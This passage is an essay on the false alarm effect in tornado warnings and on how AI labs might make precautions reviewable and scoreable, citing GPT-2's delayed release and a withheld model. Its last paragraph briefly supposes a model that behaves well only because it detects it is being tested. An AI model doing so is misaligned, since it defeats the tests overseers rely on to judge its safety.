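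Tornadoes provide stronger evidence for the false alarm effect. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with 12 to 29 percent more expected deaths. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor and colleagues, 2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter or other protective action. But people's impressions of how often warnings were false did not match the official rate.

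LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, had participants decide each night whether to salt a town's roads against ice. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms did not significantly improve their decisions, but giving them the probability of freezing did, perhaps because a night without ice does not prove a probability forecast wrong.

False alarms sometimes make people ignore later warnings. Yet it can be reasonable to keep listening to an unreliable source, because missing a real danger may do more harm than responding to a false alarm. For the same reason, emergency rooms admit many people who are not having a heart attack.

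It is unclear how far this applies to AI. People receive many weather warnings from one official service and can soon see whether each was right. Warnings about AI come from rival companies, employees and critics, often with no date for the predicted harm, and outsiders may blame all of them for one person's mistake. No study has measured whether the delay of GPT-2's full release made people doubt later warnings about AI.

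In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it could find and exploit software flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The developer Simon Willison, quoted by The Decoder, said that calling a model too dangerous is "a great way to build buzz", but he expected that the caution was justified this time. Software maintainers could check a reported flaw for themselves, whereas nobody could check OpenAI's predictions about fake news.

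### What to decide before the outcome is known

A review date makes a precaution easier to defend and lets officials change course without admitting a mistake. American officials relaxed the rules that followed Asilomar as experience with recombinant DNA accumulated. But a single review can come at the wrong time, as a review of the CFC ban would have in 1984, so regular reviews are safer. Reviewers also need new evidence and, preferably, some independence. OpenAI consulted outside researchers about GPT-2 but made the final decision itself.

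The swine flu programme shows the value of a reversible measure. The United States could have stored or discarded the vaccine, but it could not undo 40 million vaccinations. The warning label on saccharin, by contrast, was easy to remove once scientists concluded that the way the sweetener caused cancer in rats did not apply to people. Withholding an AI model is also reversible, because the company can publish it later, whereas it can't recall copies that people have downloaded. This counts in favour of OpenAI's caution in 2019, even for those who disagree with its estimate of the danger.

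People could judge warnings more fairly afterwards if experts recorded their predictions. OpenAI listed ways people might misuse GPT-2 but didn't estimate how likely each was or how soon it might happen, so nobody could score the warning later. If an expert correctly gives each of ten unrelated dangers a 10 percent chance, there is about a one-in-three chance that none will happen, even if nobody takes precautions. Without written estimates, that expert would seem to have raised ten false alarms.

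The most useful predictions concern things people can measure whether or not the disaster comes, like chlorine in the stratosphere. An AI company that adopts a safeguard could publish how often it expects a model to misbehave in contained tests with the safeguard and without it. If the model behaves equally well in both sets of tests, the company would have a reason to remove the safeguard, provided the tests are realistic and the model is not behaving well only because it has detected them.
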